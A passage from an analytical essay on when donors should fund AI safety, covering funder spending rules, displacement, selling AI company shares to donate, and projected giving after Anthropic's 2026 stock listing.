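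Longview's 2026 figure is twice what it moved in the first half of the year, and money that passes through two funders may be counted twice. If the figures are accurate, the total rises from about $490 million to $1.8 billion, while Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 56%. Coefficient Giving's decisions still matter more than anyone else's, but a small donor can no longer use its plans alone to predict the value of a dollar donated next year.

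### When a small donor's timing hardly matters

A large funder that can move money freely between years should spend so that its last dollar does as much good in one year as in another, counting investment returns and the risk that money stops mattering. If its last dollar in 2027 would do more good than its last dollar in 2026, it should grant less in 2026 and more in 2027. Once the two are equal, a small donor who earns the same return and shares the funder's forecasts would do equal good by giving in either year.

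Suppose a funder has $1.85 billion to spend over two years. It earns 20% a year, estimates a 15% chance that money stops mattering before next year, and finds that the value of its last dollar each year is inversely proportional to that year's spending. It spends $1 billion this year and keeps $850 million, which grows to $1.02 billion. Next year's last dollar does 1.00 ÷ 1.02 = 0.98 times as much good as this year's. The one-year rule gives 1.20 × 0.85 × 0.98 = 1.00, so a donor with $10,000 neither gains nor loses by waiting.

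One commenter in a 2025 forum discussion used this argument to justify assuming that a donation to AI safety does about the same amount of good whichever year it is made. When another commenter objected that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to spend optimally, the first replied that hiring is also a form of spending. A funder should hire until another dollar on staff does as much good as another dollar in grants. Anyone who expects the value of a funder's grants to fall over time is therefore claiming that the funder is making a mistake.

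But Berger had already said that the funder made one, and a failed search for a senior hire shows that money can't always buy the right person in time. Plans can also be reasonable when made and wrong a few months later, as the March 2026 warning was. Even a perfectly managed funder divides its spending between years according to its own beliefs. A donor who puts the chance that money stops mattering next year at 35%, rather than the funder's 15%, would get 1.20 × 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.76 in the example, and so should give now.

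### When timing does matter

Suppose the same funder has enough staff to vet only $600 million this year. The remaining $1.25 billion grows to $1.5 billion, and by next year the funder has hired enough people to spend it all. Next year's last dollar then does 600 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4 times as much good as this year's. The one-year rule gives 1.20 × 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.41, so a gift now does about 2.5 times as much good as a gift next year. Even if the donor chooses projects that are 30% worse than the ones the staff would have found, giving now does 1.7 times as much good.

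This result depends on the shortage being temporary. If the funder can again vet only $600 million next year, the last dollar does equal good in both years and the rule gives 1.02, which slightly favours waiting. Coefficient Giving is hiring aggressively and spending much more each year, so its shortage looks more like a temporary one. Small donors therefore have reason to fund groups in its queue soon.

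The funder's yearly totals matter much less for work it refuses to support. Suppose it won't fund a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and the group raises $1 million a year from small donors. If new supporters will raise that to $1.5 million next year, the one-year rule gives 1.20 × 0.85 × (1.0 ÷ 1.5) = 0.68, and the donor should give now. If instead a large supporter is about to leave and the budget will fall to $700,000, the rule gives 1.46, and the donor should wait until next year, perhaps promising the money in advance so that the group doesn't lay anyone off.

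Some groups limit how much they take from one funder, to protect their independence or to avoid collapse if that funder leaves. If a group accepts at most half its budget from Coefficient Giving and has reached that limit, a $10,000 gift from someone else allows it to accept another $10,000 from Coefficient Giving, which would otherwise have spent that money on its least valuable grant. If the group does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as that grant, the donor's own dollar does 1.5 units of good, and moving a Coefficient Giving dollar from that grant to the group adds 0.5, for a total of 2.0. Next year new donors may give the group so much that the limit no longer restricts Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving could then fund the group until another dollar did only 1.0 units of good, and the one-year rule would give 1.20 × 0.85 × (1.0 ÷ 2.0) = 0.51. Groups usually know whether they have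 such a limit and can tell a donor who asks.

A fall in the large funders' wealth would have the opposite effect on timing. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from an AI model and would have guessed higher. If grants also fell by 80%, the last dollar would do five times as much good under the assumptions used here, so a 10% chance of a crash would raise the average good done per dollar to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times its level without one. This is a reason to hold savings outside AI companies. Another commenter thought that funding might be worth much less after such a crash. If a dollar then did only twice as much good, the average would be 1.1.

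### Displacing the large funder's money

A common objection to small gifts is that they only replace money the large funder would have given. If a group needs $1 million and Coefficient Giving always covers what other donors don't, a $10,000 gift still leaves the group with $1 million and saves Coefficient Giving $10,000.

In 2015, Good Ventures could have paid for everything GiveWell's top charities needed. GiveWell worried that if Good Ventures waited to see what individuals gave and then filled the remaining gaps, the charities would be fully funded but individuals would have no reason to give. GiveWell called this "funging". Matching every individual dollar would encourage people to give, but would let their choices determine where Good Ventures' money went. GiveWell settled on a fixed split, in which Good Ventures would give $44.4 million regardless of what others gave. This would cover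 all of the most valuable needs and about half of the total. GiveWell replaced the split with an overall budget in 2016, but Karnofsky still wanted to avoid a reputation for filling every funding gap.

*GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 2* finds this reasoning inconsistent. If Good Ventures has better uses for its money than the top charities, it should give them nothing. If the charities are the better use, but other donors would otherwise spend their money on something worse than Good Ventures would, it should leave as much of the funding as possible to those donors. In the first case, the objection to small gifts becomes an argument for them, because each gift frees Good Ventures' money for something better.

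Displaced money still does some good, because the funder spends it on something else. Suppose a group does three times as much good per dollar as Coefficient Giving's last grant, and Coefficient Giving responds to a $10,000 gift by cutting its own grant to the group by $8,000. The donor's average dollar then does 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times as much good as a dollar of the last grant. Even if the funder cut its grant by the full $10,000, the gift would do as much good per dollar as the last grant. The objection is therefore decisive only if the funder's last grant does almost no good.

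Displacement can also undo a donor's choice of when to give. The funder may not grant the freed $8,000 until next year. In the staff shortage example, a dollar held until then did 0.41 times as much good as a dollar granted now. If the group is as good as the funder's other grants and the funder cuts its own grant by 80% of the gift, each donated dollar does 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.53 times as much good as the donor expected.

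A funder that is short of staff is less likely to cut its grant in response to a small gift, though. The senior grantmaker who listed the reasons for funding gaps said that Coefficient Giving didn't have the capacity to check every group's new needs every few months. It is therefore unlikely to trim a grant because someone gave $10,000. It is more likely to do so after a gift of $1 million, or if a group has built up reserves by the time its grant comes up for renewal. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this problem for larger donors by letting them agree on how to split the funding before anyone gives. A small donor can ask the group what it told Coefficient Giving about its other income, and whether it would spend an extra gift before the next renewal.

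## The 2025 proposal that AI company shareholders sell and donate now

The founders and staff of AI companies may become some of the largest donors to AI safety. Many own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI that have multiplied in value, and some plan to spend much of that wealth on making AI safer. In September 2025, two AI safety researchers, Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez, posted *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later* on the forum LessWrong. They suggested that shareholders who plan to give some of their shares to reduce AI risk should sell and donate most of that portion now. They were only somewhat confident, and admitted that the post was one-sided because most readers already knew the case for holding. If AI company shares soar in the years before powerful AI, a donor who holds them will have much more to give.

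Selling and donating are separate decisions, since a shareholder can sell, invest the money elsewhere and donate later. Some of Eth and Perez's arguments support donating soon, while others support only moving money out of a single company's stock.

### A fivefold gain that buys less

They argued first that much more money would reach the field within one or two years. They estimated that safety donors had tens of billions of dollars and that the field spent hundreds of millions a year, a few percent of that wealth. Much of the remaining wealth was in shares that the owners could not yet sell. They also expected governments and newly worried billionaires to contribute. Large funders' giving has since risen several-fold, though most of the increase came from donors who were already active.

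Because donations have diminishing returns, this forecast is a reason to give early. Suppose the field spends $500 million this year. Safety donors also hold $1 billion of shares in one AI company, and most of them can't sell for two years. After that, they will donate the full $1 billion in a single year, on top of $500 million from other funders. As in earlier examples, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the year's spending. One donor can sell $100,000 of shares today.

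| Choice | Size of gift | Field's spending in that year | Good done, in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and give now | $100,000 | $0.5 billion | $100,000 |
| Hold, and the price stays flat | $100,000 | $1.5 billion | $33,000 |
| Hold, and the price rises fivefold | $500,000 | $5.5 billion | $45,000 |
| Switch to another stock, which alone rises fivefold | $500,000 | $1.5 billion | $167,000 |

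The fivefold gain in the shared stock increases the good done by only about a third. The holder's gift can never do more than $50,000 worth of good, however high the price goes, because everyone else's gifts grow in proportion. The last row has an equally large gain, but the other donors don't share it.

The result depends on how steeply returns diminish. With Cook's milder guess for safety research, the holder in the third row would do $93,000 worth of good, which is close to breaking even. The result depends even more on how quickly the other shareholders give. If they spread their $5 billion over five years, the field would spend $1.5 billion a year, and the holder would do $167,000 worth of good, before discounting for the chance that money stops mattering. Some may well spread out their giving, because US law limits how much of their income donors can deduct each year. One forum commenter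 said that with such a windfall they would give only the deductible maximum each year.

Diminishing returns matter even to a donor whose own gift is too small to cause them, as Paul Christiano explained in 2013 in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*. If markets do 10% better, other donors are also about 10% richer, so any cause can expect about 10% more money, whether it has one donor or a million. Christiano still thought altruists should own shares, because historical returns had more than made up for this effect.

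*Against much financial risk tolerance* makes a similar argument and adds that donors without start-up shares should invest especially cautiously, to offset the risks founders bring to the common pool. A commenter objected that stock prices have little to do with the need for, say, disaster relief. This objection is reasonable for global health, but in AI safety a few companies account for much of the donors' wealth.

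Rising AI share prices may not give safety advocates more political influence, because opponents of regulation own AI shares too. Eth and Perez estimated that safety advocates spent about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend over $100 million opposing regulation. On those figures, advocates had about 9% of the combined money. If influence depends on that share, a fivefold increase for both sides, to $50 million and $500 million, would leave the advocates' influence unchanged. Eth and Perez also expected money to matter less once voters cared strongly about AI, because politicians would then have more reason to follow public opinion.

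### Gifts that help groups use later money

Eth and Perez also compared early donations to shares in a growing company. A gift now can help an organisation hire and build a reputation, so it can use larger gifts later. In politics, a weak first law can help a stronger one pass later. They gave the example of the US Civil Rights Act of 1957, a limited law that set precedents for the much broader acts of 1964 and 1965.

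They did not estimate how fast this kind of investment grows, but a simple case shows when it beats holding shares. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year and can manage at most 50% growth each year. If a donor gives it $500,000 now, it spends $1.5 million this year and can use $2.25 million next year. Without the gift, it can use only $1.5 million next year. The early gift therefore lets the group use another $750,000 from other donors. That is valuable if next year's donors have more money than good places to give it, but if money stays scarce, the group may be unable to raise the extra amount.

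The same reasoning applies to donors who own no AI shares. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and usually gives half of each year's income, considered donating some savings too for this reason. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. According to a post on the EA Forum (2026), by May 2026 Kaufman's household was giving a larger share of its income than in earlier years, partly to prepare organisations for the money to come.

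Kaufman's commenters doubted that the money would arrive on schedule. One gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares, and another warned that people who become rich often find reasons to keep money they had meant to give away. If many shareholders keep their money, later donations will be scarcer and more valuable, which favours waiting. But a shareholder who waits may also decide not to give, a risk that giving now removes.

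Another commenter expected Anthropic's staff to fund research into how AI models work internally, but not to fund Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If that is right, donors to Pause AI have less reason to hurry.

### Holding the same stock as everyone else

Eth and Perez accepted that safety donors had good reasons to invest heavily in AI, but suspected that donors as a group held too much of their wealth in a few AI companies. Apart from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, most of the field's wealth seemed to be in those companies' shares.

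When other safety donors hold a company's shares, a donor can do more good by holding cash, even if the shares have a high expected return. Suppose safety donors own only one company's shares, which are equally likely to triple or halve, and will give everything away. If the shares triple, the field has three times as much money and each dollar does a third as much good. If they halve, each dollar does twice as much good. A donor who keeps the shares does the same amount of good either way, since 3 × ⅓ and 0.5 × 2 both equal 1. A donor who sells and keeps cash does ⅓ as much good in the first case and twice as much in the second, an average of 1.17 times as much, even though the shares have an expected return of 75%. The real effect is smaller because some donors hold other assets, but it can still outweigh a large difference in returns. The donation adviser Jack Lewars notes in *Most donors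 get risk wrong* (2026) that after a crash, only donors who had diversified would have money to give.

This argument for selling applies equally to someone who won't donate for years, and so does the point that private shares are hard to sell. A donor who sells when the company allows it and then buys shares in listed AI companies can keep betting on AI and still donate whenever they choose.

Eth and Perez also argued for selling now because they expected AI company shares to do best if powerful AI arrives soon, when donors would most regret not having spent earlier. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, the shares rise fivefold, but there is only a 30% chance of having time to use the money. If progress is slow, they gain 20% and the chance is 95%. On average, holding then does 1.32 times as much good as giving now, and diminishing returns would reduce that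 further. Multiplying the average gain by the average chance would wrongly give 1.94, because it ignores that the largest gains come when money is least likely to be usable. Donors who believe that money will be most useful in the last months before powerful AI would reject the 30%, and for them the shares' tendency to do best when AI arrives soon is a reason to hold.

A commenter pointed out a similar problem for staff who think their own employer is the most responsible AI company. If it wins the race, their shares will be very valuable, but their donations may be less necessary. If a more reckless company pulls ahead, they may wish they had sold earlier and spent the money on regulation.

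### What shareholders did

Staff can usually sell shares only when their company permits it. In October 2025, a few weeks after the post, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and some put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reports that staff had waited roughly 18 months to donate shares in a round the company had told them to expect.

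Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around such delays. An outside donor with cash would take over an employee's interest in some Anthropic shares, and the employee could direct the cash to charity at once. As of April 2025, Anthropic was not very interested. If the outside donor would have given the cash to AI safety anyway, the swap would bring forward less money than it seems to.

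Anthropic's value rose more than fivefold within a year of Eth and Perez's advice to sell. Its valuation was $183 billion in September 2025 and $350 billion in February 2026, not counting the $30 billion that investors added. By mid-April some investors were offering to invest at about $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), and by August the valuation was $965 billion. When Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell in April, many preferred to keep their shares, and Lewars notes that buyers could not get as many as they wanted.

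Even so, holding increased the good donors could do for AI safety by much less than it increased the value of their shares. If the value of an additional dollar fell in proportion to the 3.7-fold rise expected in large funders' giving, a dollar in 2026 did about 27% as much good as one in 2025. After a fivefold gain, donating in 2026 would therefore do about 1.4 times as much good as donating in 2025, or slightly less because the company issued new shares. The year was exceptionally good for the stock, and much of the gain was unrealized. Donors who held came out modestly ahead by this measure, but they took a large risk, and large gifts from AI company staff would further reduce the advantage of holding.

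### The value of another year's knowledge

The main objection in the discussion was that donors will know more in a year. One commenter valued $1 given now to their favourite project as highly as $1.70 given to it a year later, so they should wait only if they expected a return above 70%. But they might find a better project during that year, so they valued $1.40 that they could then give to anything as highly as $1.70 reserved for their current favourite. That lowered the required return to 40%.

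The figures were invented, but they show how to estimate the value of learning. The freedom to choose later makes each dollar worth 1.70 ÷ 1.40 = 1.21 times as much. A 30% chance of finding a project 1.7 times as good would produce that increase, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.7 = 1.21. A donor who has followed the field closely for years might expect a smaller increase, and a newcomer might expect a larger one. But if a donor's shares double because the whole industry has boomed, other donors will have more money too, and $1.70 next year may no longer match $1 today.

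Other commenters replied that people will know more next year mainly because of what researchers and advocates do this year, and that donors pay for much of that work. Someone unsure where to give could list the questions whose answers would change their mind and fund people to answer them. One commenter added that a donor can always expect to know more next year, so this reason alone would justify waiting until it was too late.

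Richard Ngo's donations are an example of learning by giving. After selling OpenAI shares for the first time, Ngo listed about $460,000 of grants in *My 2025 donations so far* (Ngo, 2025), of which Manifund provided $100,000. Ngo would now give $50,000 less to Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and would not fund a public debate that cost about $25,000. Together, these amounts are about 16% of the total. Ngo also learned to back researchers based on close knowledge of their work, rather than projects that the community as a whole ought to fund, and planned to spend most of the next year's budget on research assistants.

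A donor can learn like this without giving everything away. Tomasik (2016) recommends spreading donations among small, new charities, partly because a donor learns from funding several of them. A shareholder could make a few modest grants this year and use the results to guide larger ones. This works best for projects that show results within a year or two.

### What a donor-advised fund rules out

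The commenter who expected to be wiser in a year regretted having put a sizeable part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund a year earlier. They had since concluded that the best opportunities were not 501(c)(3) organisations, the US charities that such funds can grant to, which can do only limited lobbying. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that using the fund had delayed the donor's choice of where to give, and that the donor might have discovered political giving sooner if they had tried to choose well that year.

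Eth and Perez had warned against donor-advised funds for anyone not certain to give only to charities that can receive grants from them. But giving elsewhere means losing the tax savings, so the alternatives must do more good per dollar to make up for it. Suppose an employee owns $1,000 of shares that cost almost nothing, pays 24% tax on gains and saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar donated. Selling the shares leaves $760 to spend on anything. Donating them puts $1,000 in the fund and saves $350 in other taxes, so the employee gives up only $410 of spendable money. Political work is therefore the better use of the money only if it does more than about 2.4 times as much good per dollar as the charities.

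Some donors think it easily does. In December 2025, Eric Neyman, who has recommended political donations to others, estimated that gifts to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the author of a New York AI safety law, were about 25 times as valuable as gifts to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. He also thought a gift would be worth almost half as much after 31 December, because part of its value was in showing the campaign's early strength. But each donor could legally give at most $7,000, so a shareholder with millions needs to keep only a small part outside the fund for such gifts, and a larger part only if they want to pay for lobbying.

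Donor-advised funds also make it easy to delay grants. Americans hold over $300 billion in these accounts and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, about 42% of a deposit would remain after three years, ignoring investment returns. Someone who took the deduction because they expected AI soon could set a deadline for granting the money.

### Doubts that money is the constraint

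Several commenters doubted that a shortage of money was holding the field back. One thought existing funders could already have spent ten times as much but were too cautious and had trouble expanding their grantmaking, and saw no reason for these problems to disappear in a year or two. Another thought attention was scarcer than money, because projects with an obvious case could usually get funding, while important projects that were hard to assess went unfunded.

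Two people disagreed about salaries. One had left AI safety because much of the nonprofit work paid under $120,000 and their household needed at least $350,000. The other replied that many capable people would gladly work for under $50,000 and could not get even that. In one case, a six-month grant of £10,000 supported someone who produced one of the most popular pieces of research on a leading alignment forum. Both accounts suggest money could still buy more work, though the second implies it would buy far more if donors could find the right people.

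If grantmakers' time is the real constraint, holding shares helps only if that constraint eases before the new money arrives. If it eases just as the money arrives, later donors will compete to fund the same projects. A shareholder who already knows a promising researcher can give directly instead of waiting for a grantmaker. One commenter suggested that such donors also publish their reasons, which could attract other money and save the next funder some work.

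### If AI takes decades

Short timelines matter to Eth and Perez's case partly because they would lead other shareholders to give at the same time. In the example with $5 billion of shares, a holder who waited for a fivefold rise in the stock did less than half as much good as someone who gave immediately. If AI were 30 years away and shareholders spread the same $5 billion evenly over those years, they would add only $167 million a year to the field's $500 million. Each dollar would then do 75% as much good as a dollar given now, so a holder who waited for the fivefold rise would do 3.75 times as much good as one who gave at the start.

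Longer timelines also leave more time to learn from mistakes, which favours waiting. But early gifts that build organisations have more years to produce results, and donors have more years to lose interest in giving. The case against owning the same stock as everyone else doesn't depend on timelines. So a shareholder who expects transformative AI around 2050 has good reason to sell much of their stake, but a much weaker reason to donate all the proceeds this year.

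## The Anthropic stock listing and the donations expected from it

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them the day before at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

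Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised roughly 20% of the company's shares to charity and other public purposes, according to Anthropic's own count, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Outside estimates of each part add up to about 17%, or about $248 billion at the listing price. Either figure is more than 100 times the $1.8 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, so even a small fraction of the promised stock could change what another donor's dollar achieves.

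### What the founders, staff and company have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, so their pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price. A month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the price from the last private funding round. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

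The founders would not lose control of the company by giving quickly. They jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua explains that each founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast by retaining just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock sends $4 million to charity. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add another $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. At the listing price, the gifts and the match total about $66 billion.

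The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The share price would first have to stay above about $124.50 for most of six months.

The fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic, not a charity, and for now Anthropic's board decides what it pays out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the board, and that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety and other subjects. But Anthropic has so far suggested using the fund for large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, with workers who lose out to AI as the main example. Anthropic does its own safety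 research in-house. It has given no date for the fund's first payments.

### When the shares can move

A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing in which insiders may not sell their shares. For most holders of Anthropic stock it lasts up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, though it could end sooner if Anthropic reports its first-quarter results before then. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though some of their shares are released earlier. Holders can't avoid the restriction by donating their shares. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their stock until spring.

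According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the listing price, on the first day of trading. Four more batches, totalling 1.3 billion shares, become available for sale between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shares after the company reports its annual results. Those batches include a class of stock that belongs mainly to Anthropic's business partners, so only part of them could go to charity. Even so, an employee who wants to give this year may well have some shares to donate.

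### The OpenAI Foundation

The other large source of AI money is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to its programmes but has set no deadline for spending it.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy, discussed the Foundation with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in July. In the edited conversation, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich noted that the Foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. He thought it could legally do so by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, but Berger suspected that the Foundation would consider this off limits. It is unclear how much the Foundation has paid out so far.

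At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend its $25 billion. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out at least 5% a year, or $11 billion at the May valuation. AI safety funders expect about $250 million from it in 2026. One of its main areas is "AI resilience", which Berger says overlaps with work Coefficient Giving already funds.

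### Ransohoff's estimate

Six months before the listing, Nan Ransohoff, who runs the public goods team at the payments company Stripe, published a widely read forecast, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Ransohoff estimated that AI wealth would soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend. The lower figure is 10% of three pools of money.

| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At Anthropic's listing price |
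|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion = $220 billion | $220 billion (May valuation) |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of 13% of $900 billion = $90 billion | 80% of 1.69 billion shares = $112 billion |
| Anthropic's staff, with the match | $60 billion | $66 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | did not exist | $70 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $468 billion |

The estimate of assets has held up well. The founders own about 9% of Anthropic rather than 13%, but the higher valuation more than made up for the difference. For the staff, Ransohoff started from an outside estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, so Ransohoff's figure of $60 billion was cautious.

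The 10% annual payout rate is much harder to defend. Ransohoff points out that foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. But the OpenAI Foundation holds 59% of the $370 billion, so at 10% it would give $22 billion in one year, which is nearly its entire commitment. Replacing that $22 billion with the $1 billion it has promised for 2026 lowers the total from $37 billion to $16 billion. If the founders also gave 1.5% of their pledged shares a year instead of 10%, the total would be about $8 billion. Most of that would come from a few thousand Anthropic employees, who would have to arrange their donations while doing their jobs.

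Ransohoff gets the upper figure by assuming that both companies double in value and that donors worried about AI spend 15% a year. The result is $111 billion, which the essay rounds down. Anthropic's valuation rose by two-thirds between May and November, so a doubling is now plausible. The 15% is still a guess about what people will do with money that most of them can't yet access. Ransohoff acknowledges that spending could be far below these figures if donors don't find enough projects they like.

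Berger thought $400 billion in assets and 10% a year were reasonable rough numbers. The main caveat was that both depend on the valuations of two volatile companies, and that the early years are especially hard to predict. The first days of trading support this, as the combined value of the staff's gifts, the match and the Public Benefit Fund fell from $156 billion to $144 billion between 19 and 23 November. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what the AI safety field expects to receive in all of 2026.

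### How fast rich donors give

Reich thought the estimate might be far too high or far too low. In earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even after public campaigns to make them give more. At that rate, donations from the $468 billion would be $4.7 billion to $7.0 billion a year.

Reich's rate measures how much rich people give, while Ransohoff's 10% measures how quickly money already meant for charity gets spent. Reich's rate fits the founders best, because they still own their shares. It fits the staff's gifts less well, because many of those will go into donor-advised funds. Berger cited an average payout of around 20% a year for such funds. Reich replied that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts. Some donors empty theirs within a few years, and others leave the money there for life.

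Young donors with demanding jobs may belong to the second group. One commenter on Ransohoff's essay recalled asking Bill Gates, before Gates married, why he had given away so little. Gates answered that all his energy was going into Microsoft and that he would later put as much into giving the money away. He did, but a founder who does the same in the 2030s will be too late to help AI safety if the Metaculus forecast is right.

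There are also reasons to expect donors to give faster this time. Like ScienceMon, Reich thought that people who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should want to spend before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but expected the sense of danger around AI to make these donors feel more urgency. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that people working in AI are already giving. Anthropic works with Daffy, so Nash has a commercial interest in whether they give.

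*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the philanthropy advisers Geneva Global, predicts that this wave will be less transformative than people think, and lists earlier excitement over the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one sceptic offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. The founders' lock-up has since made the sceptic more likely to win.

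Even willing donors need someone to find grants. Reich has noticed that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff, and thinks they can usually manage only two of the three. The obvious solution is to give the money to an organisation like Coefficient Giving, but it is also short of grantmakers. Berger expected donors to follow existing organisations' advice for well under half of the new money. In September, Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that there was "basically no idea" how much Coefficient Giving would handle, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

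### How much may reach AI safety

Most of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writings influence many of these donors, hopes they will spend it on extreme poverty. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children. In a January essay, Amodei explained the founders' pledge mainly as a response to the economic effects of AI. Canelakes lists $440 million of other commitments by the company, of which $40 million (9%) went to a group that advocates AI safeguards and the rest to Bay Area charities, research on jobs and a fellowship for early-career workers. But many Anthropic employees joined because they worry about AI, and Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety.

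The table gives a range for 2028, the first full year after the lock-ups end. The payout rates come from the figures above. The shares going to AI safety are guesses, except the OpenAI Foundation's, which is roughly what funders expect in 2026.

| Pool | Paid out in the year | Share for AI safety | Reaches AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, with the match ($66 billion) | 5% to 20% | 10% to 30% | $0.3 billion to $4.0 billion |
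| Anthropic's founders ($112 billion) | 1% to 10% | 10% to 30% | $0.1 billion to $3.4 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund ($70 billion) | 0% to 5% | 0% to 10% | $0 to $0.4 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation ($220 billion) | 0.5% to 5% | 25% | $0.3 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Total | | | $0.7 billion to $10.4 billion |

A middle guess, the geometric mean of the low and high ends, is about $2.7 billion. The field already expects $250 million of this from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, so the new money would be about $2.5 billion. That would more than double the field's present funding, but it is less than 1% of the $468 billion.

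Much less will arrive in 2027: $0.4 billion to $4.7 billion, with a middle guess of $1.4 billion. This estimate halves the staff's figures, because staff can give most of their shares only from the spring, and leaves out the founders and the Public Benefit Fund. The next table applies the one-year rule to the new part of this money. It assumes that all other funders give $1.8 billion, as in 2026, and that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the field's funding. As in earlier examples, it also assumes a 20% return and an 85% chance that money still matters.

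| New money in 2027 | Field's total | Value of a dollar, compared with 2026 | Good done by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $2.0 billion | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| $4.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Giving now is better in all three cases. With Cook's milder guess about diminishing returns, the middle figure would be 0.72 instead of 0.61. The advantage is probably smaller than the table implies, because the number of good projects will grow too. Coefficient Giving has also raised its spending in 2026, partly because it expects this money, and its early grants have already used up some of the best opportunities.

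### Starting groups that others will fund

Someone who works on AI safety policy and communications argued on LessWrong in 2026 that small donors should give as much as they can before the large donations arrive, because new large funders won't have the staff to create organisations and will begin by expanding existing ones. On this argument, donors who pay to start organisations now will influence where the later money goes.

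Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to start a group, and there is a 20% chance that a large funder gives the group $5 million in 2028. Suppose also that the group would do 20% more good per dollar than whatever the funder would otherwise have chosen. The expected extra good is then worth 0.20 × 0.20 × $5 million = $200,000 in 2028 dollars. On the middle guess, a dollar in 2028 does 0.42 times as much good as one today, and there is a 72% chance that money still matters by then, so the extra good is worth about $61,000 today. This is on top of whatever the group achieves with the first $100,000.

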